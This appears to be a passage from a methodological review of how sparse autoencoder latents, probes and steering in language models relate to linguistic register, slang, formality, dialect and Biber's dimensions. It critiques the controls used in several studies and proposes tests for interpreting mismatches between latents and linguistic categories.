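| Classes | News reports, informational, opinion, sports reports, personal blogs, persuasion, discussion, instructional | Instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative, code |
| Largest class | News reports (6,992) | Instructional (1,159) |
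| Smallest class | Instructional (214) | Code (290) |
| Best macro $F_1$ | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Macro $F_1$ is the plain average of the $F_1$ scores for the classes, so the 214 instructional pages count as much as the 6,992 news reports. A classifier that called every page a news report would be right 30% of the time, but its macro $F_1$ would be only 0.06, because seven of the eight classes would score zero. The result of 0.71 is far higher. It is slightly inflated, because it is the best of many combinations of classifier and layer, and the study describes no separate set of pages for choosing among them, but it is still good evidence that information related to register can be recovered from the activations. Scores were higher in later layers.

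Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the gap between 0.71 and 0.98 arises because CORE has more classes and its classes are more alike. The number of classes can't explain much by itself. On the generated passages, always guessing the largest class would give a macro $F_1$ of 0.11, only 0.05 more than on CORE. Similarity is a better explanation. Code looks very different from speech, whereas news reports, sports reports and personal blogs all belong to CORE's narrative register. When the researchers plotted the texts using a separate embedding model, the CORE classes overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

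The labels probably matter too. CORE's raters often disagreed, so some of the probe's apparent errors may be reasonable answers, whereas the generated passages are probably very typical of their classes. There were also nearly six generated passages per prompt, so unless the train-test split kept passages from the same text together, the probe was tested on texts it had partly seen in training.

A researcher could separate these explanations with little extra work. Both datasets have an instructional class, and CORE's news and sports reports are narrative. The researcher could train a probe on the generated instructional and narrative passages and test it on the matching CORE pages. If the score fell sharply, the 0.98 would mostly reflect how models write and label text. The researcher could also restrict CORE to a few very different classes, and to pages where all four raters agreed. The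 class counts add up to 23,323 pages, about half of CORE. If the other half contains most of the hybrid pages, a probe for the whole corpus would score below 0.71.

As a control, the researchers trained the same probes on a version of Mistral-7B with random weights. The probes on the trained model did better on both datasets, although the control scores appear only in a graph. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues planned to treat such a result as proof that the probes rely on "true representations" and not on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because training also makes topics easier to detect, and a probe could recognize sports reports from words about sport.

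A baseline that uses only word counts would help to settle this, but the study reports none alongside its main results. Topic may affect the result, because a probe on averaged activations can use any information in them, including topic. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study on the forum LessWrong, compared versions of the same content in different forms, such as a sum written in symbols and in words. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, the most specialized latents mostly depended on the form. But when texts were compared by all their latents at once, those on the same topic were more alike. In Gemma, the formal texts also overlapped with the conversational ones.

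The CORE probe also needs a test on another corpus. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found that when their proficiency probes failed on new corpora, the probes tended to predict each level equally often, whatever the true proportions were. Anyone who uses a register probe on a new corpus should therefore compare the predicted share of each register with the actual share. If the probe predicts every register equally often in a corpus that is mostly news, it probably doesn't work on that corpus.

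### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

Kialy and colleagues searched for latents for informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model. Vocabulary is much less of a problem in their study because they chose words with both a literal and a slang sense. *Fire*, for instance, can mean flames or be used to praise a film. The word is the same in both cases, so a latent that responds only to the slang sense must be using context.

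| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two senses | 130 | 18 | 15 |
| Slang uses | 968 | 1,776 | 538 |
| Literal uses | 1,857 | 2,751 | 721 |
| Share of slang uses from the five commonest words | 23% | 79% | 58% |

People wrote all the sentences, which came from sources such as film subtitles, forums and social media. Some already had labels, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the others as slang or literal. The researchers checked the model's labels on 50 English and 100 Hebrew examples, half of them slang in each language. Precision was 0.96 for English and 0.92 for Hebrew, and recall was 1.00 and 0.98. They state that precision was at least 0.92 in all three languages, but their detailed results don't include Russian. With the actual mix of slang and literal examples in the Hebrew data, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.89.

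A reference labelled by a model is less independent than CORE, but it is easier to judge whether *fire* is literal than to judge which register a web page belongs to. The labels are probably good enough for finding strong latents, but less suitable for deciding whether a latent with 97% precision is better than one with 93%.

Kialy and colleagues recorded which latents fired on the target words at layers 9 and 20. The latents that made the top 100 by $\Delta$ in all three languages, nine at layer 9 and ten at layer 20, are the ones that far exceeded the chance average of 0.74 in the shuffling test described earlier. These two had the highest average $\Delta$ at layer 20:

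| Latent | Language | Fires on slang uses | Fires on literal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | English | 59.9% | 7.8% |
| | Hebrew | 24.0% | 2.8% |
| | Russian | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| 93521 | English | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| | Hebrew | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| | Russian | 43.0% | 1.0% |

Latent 93521, mentioned earlier, has a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.24. As with word classes, the category is spread over many latents. Most of them are also specific to one language. The three top-100 lists at layer 20 contain 250 different latents, and 210 of them appear in only one list.

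The control for vocabulary has a gap. Each word occurs in both senses, but the balance may differ from word to word, and $\Delta$ pools all the words in a language. Suppose one word has 300 slang uses and 100 literal ones, and another has 100 slang uses and 300 literal ones. A latent that fires on every use of the first word, whatever its sense, gets

$$\Delta = \frac{300}{400} - \frac{100}{400} = 0.50$$

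A latent for fires or bombs might rank highly in several languages, because words meaning "fire" are on the word list in all three and words meaning "bomb" are among the most common slang terms in both Hebrew and Russian. Shuffling the labels across all words doesn't rule this out. The solution is to calculate $\Delta$ for each word separately, average the results, and shuffle labels only among uses of the same word.

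This is unlikely to explain the best latents. To see what a latent promotes in the model's output, the researchers multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. For latents 35440 and 93521, the top tokens included *dudes*, *vibes* and *swag*. About half of the shared latents gave similar lists, and the others showed no clear pattern. Some latents that detect slang only in Hebrew or Russian also promoted English words like *gonna*, so the output lists are a poor guide to which language activates a latent.

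A more serious problem is that the slang senses often express praise or strong feeling. For example, *fire* is praise when it describes a film, but not in *a fire in London*. A latent for enthusiasm could therefore separate the two senses without representing informality. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the senses can differ in meaning, topic and emotion, and describe the latents as strongly associated with informal register. A simple test would be to check whether the latents activate on formal praise, such as *the performance was superb*, and on casual sentences with no praise or slang, such as *yeah, he's at work*.

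Slang is only part of informal language, which also includes contractions and omitted *that*. Both occur in many conversations without slang. Kialy and colleagues concede this and rely on steering to show that the latents have a broader effect.

### Steering formality in nine languages

For steering, the researchers averaged the decoder directions of the ten shared latents at layer 20 and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a single direction $\mathbf{v}$. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of it to the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at every new token:

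$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ should make the text more informal and a negative one more formal. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "The game last night was", in nine languages at six strengths from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of every completion from 0 to 1. To check the ratings, one fluent speaker per language rated 30 completions in four of the languages.

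| Language | Used to find the latents? | Correlation of strength with formality | Correlation of GPT-4o-mini with the human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 | 0.768 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 | 0.474 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 | 0.368 |
| German | No | −0.458 | 0.803 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 | Not tested |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 | Not tested |
| Thai | No | −0.499 | Not tested |
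| Georgian | No | −0.328 | Not tested |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 | Not tested |

Formality fell as $\alpha$ rose in every language, including the six that were not used to find the latents. In those six, the average rating fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Most of the change occurred at positive values of $\alpha$, so the evidence that the latents can make text more formal is weaker than the evidence that they can make it less formal.

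As a control, the researchers repeated the test in English and German with directions made from ten random latents. The average correlation was close to zero, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the shared latents under the same conditions. This shows that steering by the same amount in an arbitrary direction doesn't lower the ratings. The shared-latent correlations are stronger here than in the table because this test used only three strengths, including 150. About 10% of the steered completions switched language, nearly always to English.

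Among the unseen languages, the evidence for the result is strongest in German, because it is the only one in which a person checked the ratings. Kialy and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini could be applying an English idea of formality to Thai or Amharic. Its ratings agreed only weakly with the human rater's in Russian. Two people's ratings of the same Hebrew completions correlated at only 0.62, so people also struggle to rate formality consistently.

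Steering doesn't separate casualness from enthusiasm either. Most of the openings lead into an opinion about something, like a film or a car. In one informal completion, a party was "LIT last night!", which is both more casual and more enthusiastic. A judge that rates it as casual may be responding to either quality.

### Latents that recur without having an effect

The steering test also treated the ten latents as a group, so it does not show whether all ten make text more informal or, say, only two do. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky to assume that all of them matter.

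One study examined latents that seem to make a model start translating. In the first stage of the search, a latent had to fire strongly at a particular point in the prompt, and to fire there on more than 60% of the examples. Switching it off also had to change the model's activations in nearly the same direction each time. The study ran the search in four settings that varied the languages of the source text, the translation and the instructions. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 latents passed in all four.

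The researchers then doubled each latent's activation or set it to zero, and measured the effect on 862 new examples with COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. A latent that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. Only one of the 22 did so clearly and consistently. Doubling it improved the score by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language combinations tested. In Gemma 3 4B, the search also found 22 latents, and again only one worked as expected in nearly all of the 23 combinations.

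The successful latent in Gemma 2 mainly affected whether the model translated at all. When asked to translate from English into Chinese, the unmodified model gave something other than a Chinese translation 36% of the time. Doubling the latent lowered this to 22%, and removing it raised it to 53%. Doubling the latent made little difference to summarizing texts or finding names in them, so it wasn't a general aid to multilingual work.

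Some of the other latents would have passed a test that only removed them, and one at layer 25 might have looked like the main translation latent. Removing it lowered the English-to-Chinese score by 8.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the successful latent. But doubling it also lowered the score, by 2.0 points, so it doesn't behave like a switch for translation. Testing both directions is just as important for register.

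Nguyen and colleagues tested the latents one at a time, so some of the remaining 21 may have an effect in combination. Kialy and colleagues tested only combinations. A study of register needs both kinds of test. For the ten slang latents, researchers would steer with each latent alone, then with each group of nine.

The strength in these tests should match what each latent contributed to the original mixture. If the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ each have a length of 1, their average cosine similarity of 0.152 gives

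$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbf{d}_i\Big\| = \sqrt{10 + 90\times 0.152} \approx 4.87$$

At a strength of 100, the combined direction therefore contains $100/4.87$, or about 20.5, units of each latent's direction. Steering with one latent alone at 100 would apply that latent nearly five times as strongly as the combined direction does, and could produce an effect that the latent didn't have in the combination.

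### Scoring steered text with Biber's dimensions

Biber's dimensions could replace the model that rates formality. They would also help answer the question about enthusiasm, because they show which linguistic features changed.

Milička and colleagues provide most of the method. They used 16 models, some with several settings, and gave each one the first 500 words of the British texts whose two parts they had compared. The model had to continue in the same style. MAT scored both the continuation and the rest of the original text on Biber's six dimensions. For dimension $d$, the benchmark score is

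$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of (human continuation} - \text{model continuation)}}{\text{standard error of (second human part} - \text{first human part)}}$$

The denominator accounts for changes in a person's own style within a text. Because of the order of subtraction, a positive value on Dimension 1 means the model's text was less involved than the human one.

Most models made English texts more informational, more explicit in their references and less abstract. They were good at matching how narrative a text was. The base version of Llama 3.1, which was not trained to follow instructions, came closest to the human texts. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of a human text.

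Some of the results suggest precautions for steering experiments. The long instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's style considerably, so instructions should stay the same throughout an experiment. Scores on the first two dimensions differed between that model's chat and completion modes mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in press and academic texts. A single average over all registers would hide this. Sampling randomness had no systematic effect.

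To score steering, a researcher could use the same human openings and have one model continue each of them several times: without steering, with steering at several strengths, and with random latents. The comparison should be with the model's own unsteered text, since most models already differ from people on Dimension 1. If $D_1(t,\alpha)$ is the score for text $t$ at strength $\alpha$, a useful measure is

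$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\text{average over } t \text{ of } \big(D_1(t,\alpha) - D_1(t,0)\big)}{\text{standard deviation of (second human part} - \text{first human part)}}$$

The formula for $s$ divides by the standard deviation because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose steering raises Dimension 1 by 12 points, and the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 8. Then $s$ is 1.5, however many texts there are. Dividing by the standard error would give 15 with 100 texts and 30 with 400, although the steering had the same effect. A second unsteered continuation of each text would show how much the scores vary by chance.

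For the slang latents, a higher score on Dimension 1 would be strong evidence that steering changed more than slang. Slang is not one of Biber's 67 features, and words such as *dudes* and *vibes* are nouns, which lower the score, so adding slang alone could make a text look more informational. If the score rose, the researcher should check which features caused the rise. *So good* counts as an emphatic, so a rise that came only from emphatics would suggest enthusiasm. More contractions, questions and omitted *that* would point to a broader change in register.

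The completions that Kialy and colleagues collected are too short for dimension scores, which need several hundred words. However, steering has more opportunities to go wrong in longer texts. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts in the benchmark, and these all scored about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4. The Dimension 1 score is further towards the informational end than the average for academic prose, so a researcher looking only at the scores could mistake the failure for a change of register. Reading the texts with the most extreme scores should reveal such failures.

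The approach also requires a set of dimensions for the language. Milička and colleagues used separate dimensions for Czech, and models did much worse in Czech than in English. The best model in Czech had an overall shift close to 40, and the worst models in English were only slightly above that. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because the overall shift combines eight dimensions in Czech and six in English, and because the standard errors depend on the number of texts. If all the dimensions shifted equally, the two extra ones would raise the total by only 15%, so they can't explain most of the gap. For languages without a set of dimensions, human ratings are still the better choice.

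### Dialect in hidden states

The evidence on dialect comes from probes and comparisons of activations, and includes no tests of individual latents. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compares pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English (which the paper abbreviates as "SAE") and one in African American English or another dialect. Pairing the texts removes most of the effect of topic, an advantage over comparing CORAAL interviews with a different corpus.

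Yang gave nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families reasoning problems in both varieties, and trained a probe on each model's activations at the point where the model gave its answer. The probe identified each problem's dialect with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Some of that accuracy might have come from the tokenizer, which tends to split African American English into more tokens, so Yang also fed the text to the models one character at a time. Accuracy fell to 86% in the smallest Gemma model but stayed above 94% in the other eight, so the usual division into tokens isn't the main source of the probe's accuracy.

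In another test, Yang averaged the activations over each text and measured how similar the averages were between the two versions. Similarity was low at the input, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. Typing errors and translations into other languages produced the same pattern. At the last layer, dialect versions were closer to the standard text than ten of the eleven other kinds of altered text were.

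Despite this similarity, African American English lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems by 3.1 percentage points, while typing errors and translations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. A high average similarity can therefore hide a difference that matters. But the probe doesn't show that the models lose accuracy because they recognize the dialect. Testing this would require removing the dialect information from the activations and seeing whether accuracy recovers.

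It is also unclear whether the probe detects dialect or register. Yang lists tokens that appeared in only one of the two varieties across several datasets, including *wanna* and *lil* for dialect and *Calculate* and *regardless* for standard English. Speakers of many dialects say *wanna* in casual conversation, and few people say *regardless* to a friend. If the African American English versions are also more casual, a probe for informality could separate the pairs. Testing the probe on casual standard English would show whether it is detecting informality, and comparing the Dimension 1 scores of the paired texts would measure how much they differ in register.

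Another possible explanation is that the probe detects surprising text, since African American English was harder for all nine base models to predict. Yang's existing samples of standard English with typing errors could be used to test this. If the probe labels those samples as African American English, it is detecting something other than dialect.

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) did include a vocabulary baseline in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They asked Gemma 3 4B to write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. A probe on the activations identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy. A classifier using the words and word pairs in the finished texts was only 37.1% accurate, and the rates of passives, hedges and other grammatical features in the full texts didn't differ significantly between the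 two groups.

The probe may have detected the instruction to write as a British academic. The prompts named the nationality, and they were still in the model's context as it wrote. The researchers left the prompt's own tokens out of the analysis, but the activations on later tokens can carry information from the prompt. This explanation is simpler than concluding that the model represents a difference in style that doesn't show in its writing.

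The baseline of 37.1% is also odd, because guessing would give 50%. The study's design may explain it. Each of the 45 prompt templates produced three British and three Chinese texts on the same subject. When one British text is held out, the training set can contain the other two British texts and all three Chinese ones, so a classifier that relies on topic words will tend to label the held-out text Chinese. Holding out all six texts from a template together would give a fairer baseline. The probe did well in most tests on a different set of templates, so it had learned more than the subjects of the texts.

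Probing a model while it writes in a requested register has the same problem, because the probe can detect a request for academic prose even if the result isn't academic. The remedy is to save the finished text, run it through the model again without the prompt, and train the probe on those activations. Any information about register that the probe finds must then come from the text itself.

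## Working out what a mismatch means

Even after a careful check, a latent may fire consistently on texts that share no register, or a register may have no latent that tracks it. Either result could be a discovery about the model, a fault in the SAE or a mistake in the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a search for a grammatical distinction could fail because of the choice of activations or the SAE's constraints, training data or encoder. The reference may also be wrong, or the category may have no counterpart in the model.

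| Explanation | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | Errors cluster on difficult words or disputed pages | People judge the disagreements without knowing which side is which |
| The SAE is at fault | A probe on the raw activations succeeds where latents fail | Repeat the search in SAEs with other random starts and sizes |
| Register is a continuous quantity | Many narrow latents each cover a slice of the register | Rewrite texts in small steps from casual to formal and watch the activations |
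| The distinction is real but linguists haven't listed it | A latent adds to predictions that already use linguistic features | People mark it in new texts, using only a written definition |
| The category has no single mechanism | The model handles the register well, but no latent or small group controls it | Steer, and see whether all the linguistic features of the register change together |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. It makes sense to work down the table, because checking disputed labels takes a day or two, while retraining SAEs and running interventions take much longer.

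### Mistakes in the reference

Taggers make more errors in some registers than in others, and the people who labelled web pages often disagreed, so a good latent can get a poor score. Suppose a latent for passives fires on 1,000 words and the tagger calls 700 of them passives, so the latent's measured precision is 0.70. Two annotators then look at 100 of the 300 disputed words, mixed with 100 on which the latent and the tagger agree. If they decide that 80 of the disputed words are passives, the latent was right about roughly 240 of the 300. If the 700 undisputed words are also passives, its precision is about 0.94.

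Including undisputed words also keeps the annotators from guessing that every item is disputed and favouring one side. They should check some tagged passives where the latent did not activate as well. If they recheck only the apparent false alarms, the latent's measured precision can rise but not fall, and they won't find the passives it misses, even if it misses half of them.

When a category has no matching latent, a probe on the raw activations helps locate the problem. If the probe also fails, and both it and the best latents do much better on pages where all the raters agreed, the labels are a likely cause. If the probe does well on the existing labels, they can't be too bad, and the SAE is the next thing to check.

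### Faults in the sparse autoencoder

We can narrow this down further with three probes for the register, one each on the raw activations $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and the error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If the register is easy to detect in $\mathbf{x}$ but not in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the SAE has lost it, and it should be detectable in the error. If the probe on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ succeeds but no single latent detects the register, the information is still in the reconstruction but spread across several latents.

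Splitting can cause a mismatch. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Larger SAEs tend to split features more, so a researcher who finds no latent for legal writing should also look in a smaller SAE trained on the same layer.

Absorption is harder to notice, because a general latent exists but has holes in it, like the "math" latent that doesn't fire on algebra. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a result by Chanin and colleagues that explains why training produces such holes. Suppose a model marks academic prose with a direction $\mathbf{a}$ and adds a second direction $\mathbf{b}$ for chemistry papers, all of which are academic. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activation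 is $\mathbf{a}$ on most academic prose and $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ on chemistry papers. Here are two SAEs that both reconstruct every activation perfectly:

| | Faithful SAE | SAE with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ | $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ |
| Encoder directions | $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ | $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ |
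| Latents on for most academic prose | The first | The first |
| Latents on for chemistry papers | Both | The second |
| Sparsity penalty on chemistry papers | $1+1=2$ | $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ |

Training favors the second SAE because its penalty is lower. Its "academic prose" latent does not activate on any chemistry paper, even though the model represents those papers as academic. In one comparison of many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and was higher for larger and sparser SAEs. The researchers measured absorption against the directions of trained probes, so the rate also depends on how good those probes were.

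When absorption is the cause, the misses have something in common. A researcher can list the academic texts on which the latent does not fire and look for another latent that fires on most of them. The decoder direction of that second latent shows whether it has absorbed the general category. In the example, $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the direction for academic prose, while a latent that represented only chemistry would have a similarity of zero. If the misses are scattered over all subjects, the low recall needs another explanation.

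The match may also depend on the training run. SAEs start from random weights, and two runs on the same data can produce different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their random seeds, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any.

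Larger SAEs may be much less consistent between runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a match rate of about 30% for large SAEs and reports 93% for its own SAE, which had 15 latents.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 were mostly minor. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for this difference, but switching off the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents also mentioned grammatical roles and constructions more often. Instability is therefore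 a less likely explanation for a missing grammatical latent than for a missing word-fragment latent, at least in this model.

Running the same search in several SAEs trained with different seeds can test whether a mismatch is specific to one SAE. If a latent for online discussions turns up in four out of five, its absence from the fifth is weak evidence about the model. The settings should vary too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98% of the features when 20 latents could fire on each input, but only 23% when 50 could.

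Sometimes the encoder alone causes the mismatch. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's encoder is almost linear and may be too simple to find the best combination of latents. To test for this, a researcher can keep the decoder directions and replace the encoder with a slower search, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time to reduce the remaining error. If the missing latent now fires on the right texts, the SAE had learned the direction but its encoder failed to use it.

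### Register as a continuous quantity

An SAE is well suited to things that are either present or absent. For example, a latent can be on when a model writing a rhyme has chosen "rabbit" to end the next line, and off otherwise. Formality may instead be a running summary that the model adjusts slightly with every word, so that no text has it or lacks it completely.

An SAE can still reconstruct such a quantity, but it may do so by dividing it into separate ranges. Suppose a model represents formality as an angle on a quarter circle of radius 1, from 0° for chat to 90° for contracts. If only one latent can fire at a time, three latents at 15°, 45° and 75° can reconstruct every text with an error of at most $\sin 15^\circ$, or 0.26. Nine evenly spaced latents reduce this to $\sin 5^\circ$, or 0.09. Each of the nine would fire on a narrow range of texts and might get a description such as "trade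 magazines", although the model has no boundary there. A larger SAE would divide formality into even narrower ranges, which would eventually reflect which texts happened to be in its training data and work poorly on texts from elsewhere.

Nelson and colleagues similarly describe SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. Every run produces the same patches only under certain conditions, including a small reconstruction error and enough data from every part of the surface. Register could plausibly have a curved or many-dimensional shape, since Biber needed several dimensions to describe it.

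Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, where the unstable latents changed from run to run but together spanned much the same space, as if each SAE had divided the same region differently. These latents mostly responded to word fragments and punctuation, so the result shows that SAEs can divide a region arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that they do so with register.

Latents that fire very often suggest that slicing isn't inevitable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studied dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were by-products of training. The team removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. The dense latents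 therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

Many frequently active latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a scale that runs both ways. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a close opposite. If a pair has activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, then $z_1 - z_2$ is a continuous score, and a researcher can correlate its average over a text with Dimension 1. A search that checks only whether a latent fires in a text would miss the pair, because both latents fire in nearly every text.

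Some dense pairs have no fixed meaning. The two halves of one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When text was generated by steering with such pairs, a judge model that saw examples from the same context could usually tell which half the new text resembled, and was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases. With examples from other contexts, it was unsure in 53% to 80%. A pair like this could mark every switch between narration and dialogue in a novel and still match no register across a corpus. This would show up as a strong relationship within single texts that changes direction from one text to the next.

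To test whether a model represents formality as a continuous quantity, a researcher could rewrite a set of texts in five small steps from casual to formal, keeping the content the same, and use a tagger to confirm that the grammar changes gradually. If the representation is continuous, the texts should move steadily along a probe's direction while individual latents switch on and off in turn. A sudden jump at one step would suggest that the model represents casual and formal text as separate categories.

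Testing latents on a new corpus helps to distinguish arbitrary slices from ordinary splitting. Ordinary splitting produces latents for real subcategories, such as commas and question marks, and these work in any corpus. If a group of narrow latents detects formal writing well in one corpus and badly in another, while a probe on the raw activations works in both, the latents probably represent arbitrary slices.

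### Distinctions that linguists haven't listed

Linguists chose their categories to describe human language, and a model trained to predict text may rely on different ones. The best evidence that latents contain something beyond the linguists' categories comes from a study of AI-written text. AI-written text is defined by its writer rather than its situation, so it isn't a register, but the study compares latents directly with a very long list of linguistic features.

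Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to separate human writing from the output of 41 language models. One classifier used over 930 linguistic features, including punctuation marks, word classes, grammatical relations and function words. The others used only latents from Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions had scored above 0.7. The researchers tested three versions of these. In the first, they left the model and its published SAEs unchanged. In the second, they trained the SAEs further on the texts for the detection task. In the third, they also trained the model for that task. The table shows $F_1$ as a percentage.

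| Classifier | Familiar data | COLING, first new set | COLING, second new set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Latents, nothing retrained | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Latents, SAEs retrained | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Latents, model and SAEs retrained | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The last three columns show results on unfamiliar data, two sets from the COLING competition on detecting AI text and one from a separate benchmark called RAID. The latents beat the linguistic features everywhere, usually by a wide margin, but the version with a retrained model was only 3.4 points ahead on the second COLING set. Retraining made the model very good at familiar data but less reliable elsewhere.

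On peer reviews for scientific conferences, the difference almost disappeared, with the linguistic features reaching an $F_1$ of at least 99.4 and the latents at least 99.8. Dugan and colleagues suspect that confounds made this task too easy. For instance, one latent that responded to double colons after bold headings fired in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. When a formatting habit reveals the source of a review, any method that can count punctuation will do well, so the similar scores don't show that the two sets of features capture the same things.

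The latents' lead on unfamiliar data shows that they carry useful information the 930 features lack, but that information may not be about grammar or style. In the version with nothing retrained, the most influential latents mostly concerned subject matter and source, such as HTML code and the standard wording of software licences. The linguistic features were designed to leave most of that out.

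The lead also doesn't show that the latents' descriptions are right. The classifier uses only a weighted sum of the latents' activations, so shuffling the descriptions among the chosen latents would leave every number in the table unchanged. The descriptions affected only the choice of latents, through their scores, and a description can score well even if it is too broad, like "the years 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that fires only on "2000".

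Dugan and colleagues also checked some descriptions informally by having language models turn them into search patterns. About half matched their latents almost perfectly. The others were too broad to varying degrees.

A further experiment tested the descriptions more directly by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrite texts to remove only what a description mentioned. The researchers then compared the change in the detector's output with the latent's contribution to it. On peer reviews, the two correlated at about 0.8 and had the same sign for 89% to 99% of latents. On the COLING texts, the correlations were between 0.41 and 0.62, and the signs agreed for 60% to 81% of latents, where chance would give about 50%. The lowest figures came from the version with nothing retrained. The descriptions are therefore informative, but much less reliable on varied text than one might expect from the detector's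 $F_1$. The rewriting also changed other latents, though by less than the intended one.

Some of the latents that pointed to human reviewers represent familiar linguistic features. One responded to *I* at the start of a sentence, and another to *seem* used to soften an opinion. So before calling a latent a discovery, a researcher should check whether known features predict its activations.

The next step is to add the latent to a classifier that already uses linguistic features and word counts, and see whether predictions improve on a different corpus. If they do, somebody should write a definition of the feature and give it to annotators who have never seen the latent's activations. If the annotators agree with each other on new texts, and the latent fires where they mark the feature, linguists have a new feature to count. But the definition is based on this latent's activations, so it is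 not yet an independent check on the latent. Finding the same distinction in an unrelated model would be much stronger evidence.

### Categories without a single mechanism

A category can describe behaviour accurately even if no part of the system corresponds to it. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that linguists can learn a lot about language from language models, but that the models don't replace linguistic theory. Futrell and Mahowald use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns", in which a pattern is real if it helps to explain and predict what a system does, whether or not it matches one mechanism inside.

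Futrell and Mahowald explain this by comparing grammar to belief in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to 25 commentaries on the article. Most people believe the moon is not made of cheese, although few have ever had the thought. There is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief, but the belief still predicts what they would say if asked. Futrell and Mahowald think the categories of linguistic theory plausibly work the same way in both brains and language models.

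Two commentators, Nefdt and Ladyman, suggest that this gets Dennett's idea backwards. In the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, very simple lower-level rules for switching cells on a grid produce complicated moving shapes. In language, however, the lower level is the messy one. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are also real patterns with complicated causes.

As its title suggests, Millière's (2026) commentary, *Keeping it real: language models implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks*, is more hopeful about finding mechanisms. According to Futrell and Mahowald's reply, he is sympathetic to the idea of real patterns but thinks they may undersell interpretability research, which could "test, in unprecedented detail, which algorithms statistical learners converge on". They share his enthusiasm for this research but doubt that the answers will be so clean, and they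 warn that a very flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

Much of this disagreement is about what future experiments will find. For register, the question is whether something in the model makes the linguistic features of a dimension rise and fall together. Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve the same purpose, but a shared purpose doesn't require a shared mechanism. A model could use one mechanism to choose contractions and another to choose questions, each responding separately to signs that the text is a conversation. Dimension 1 would then describe the model's output well even though nothing in the model represented it.

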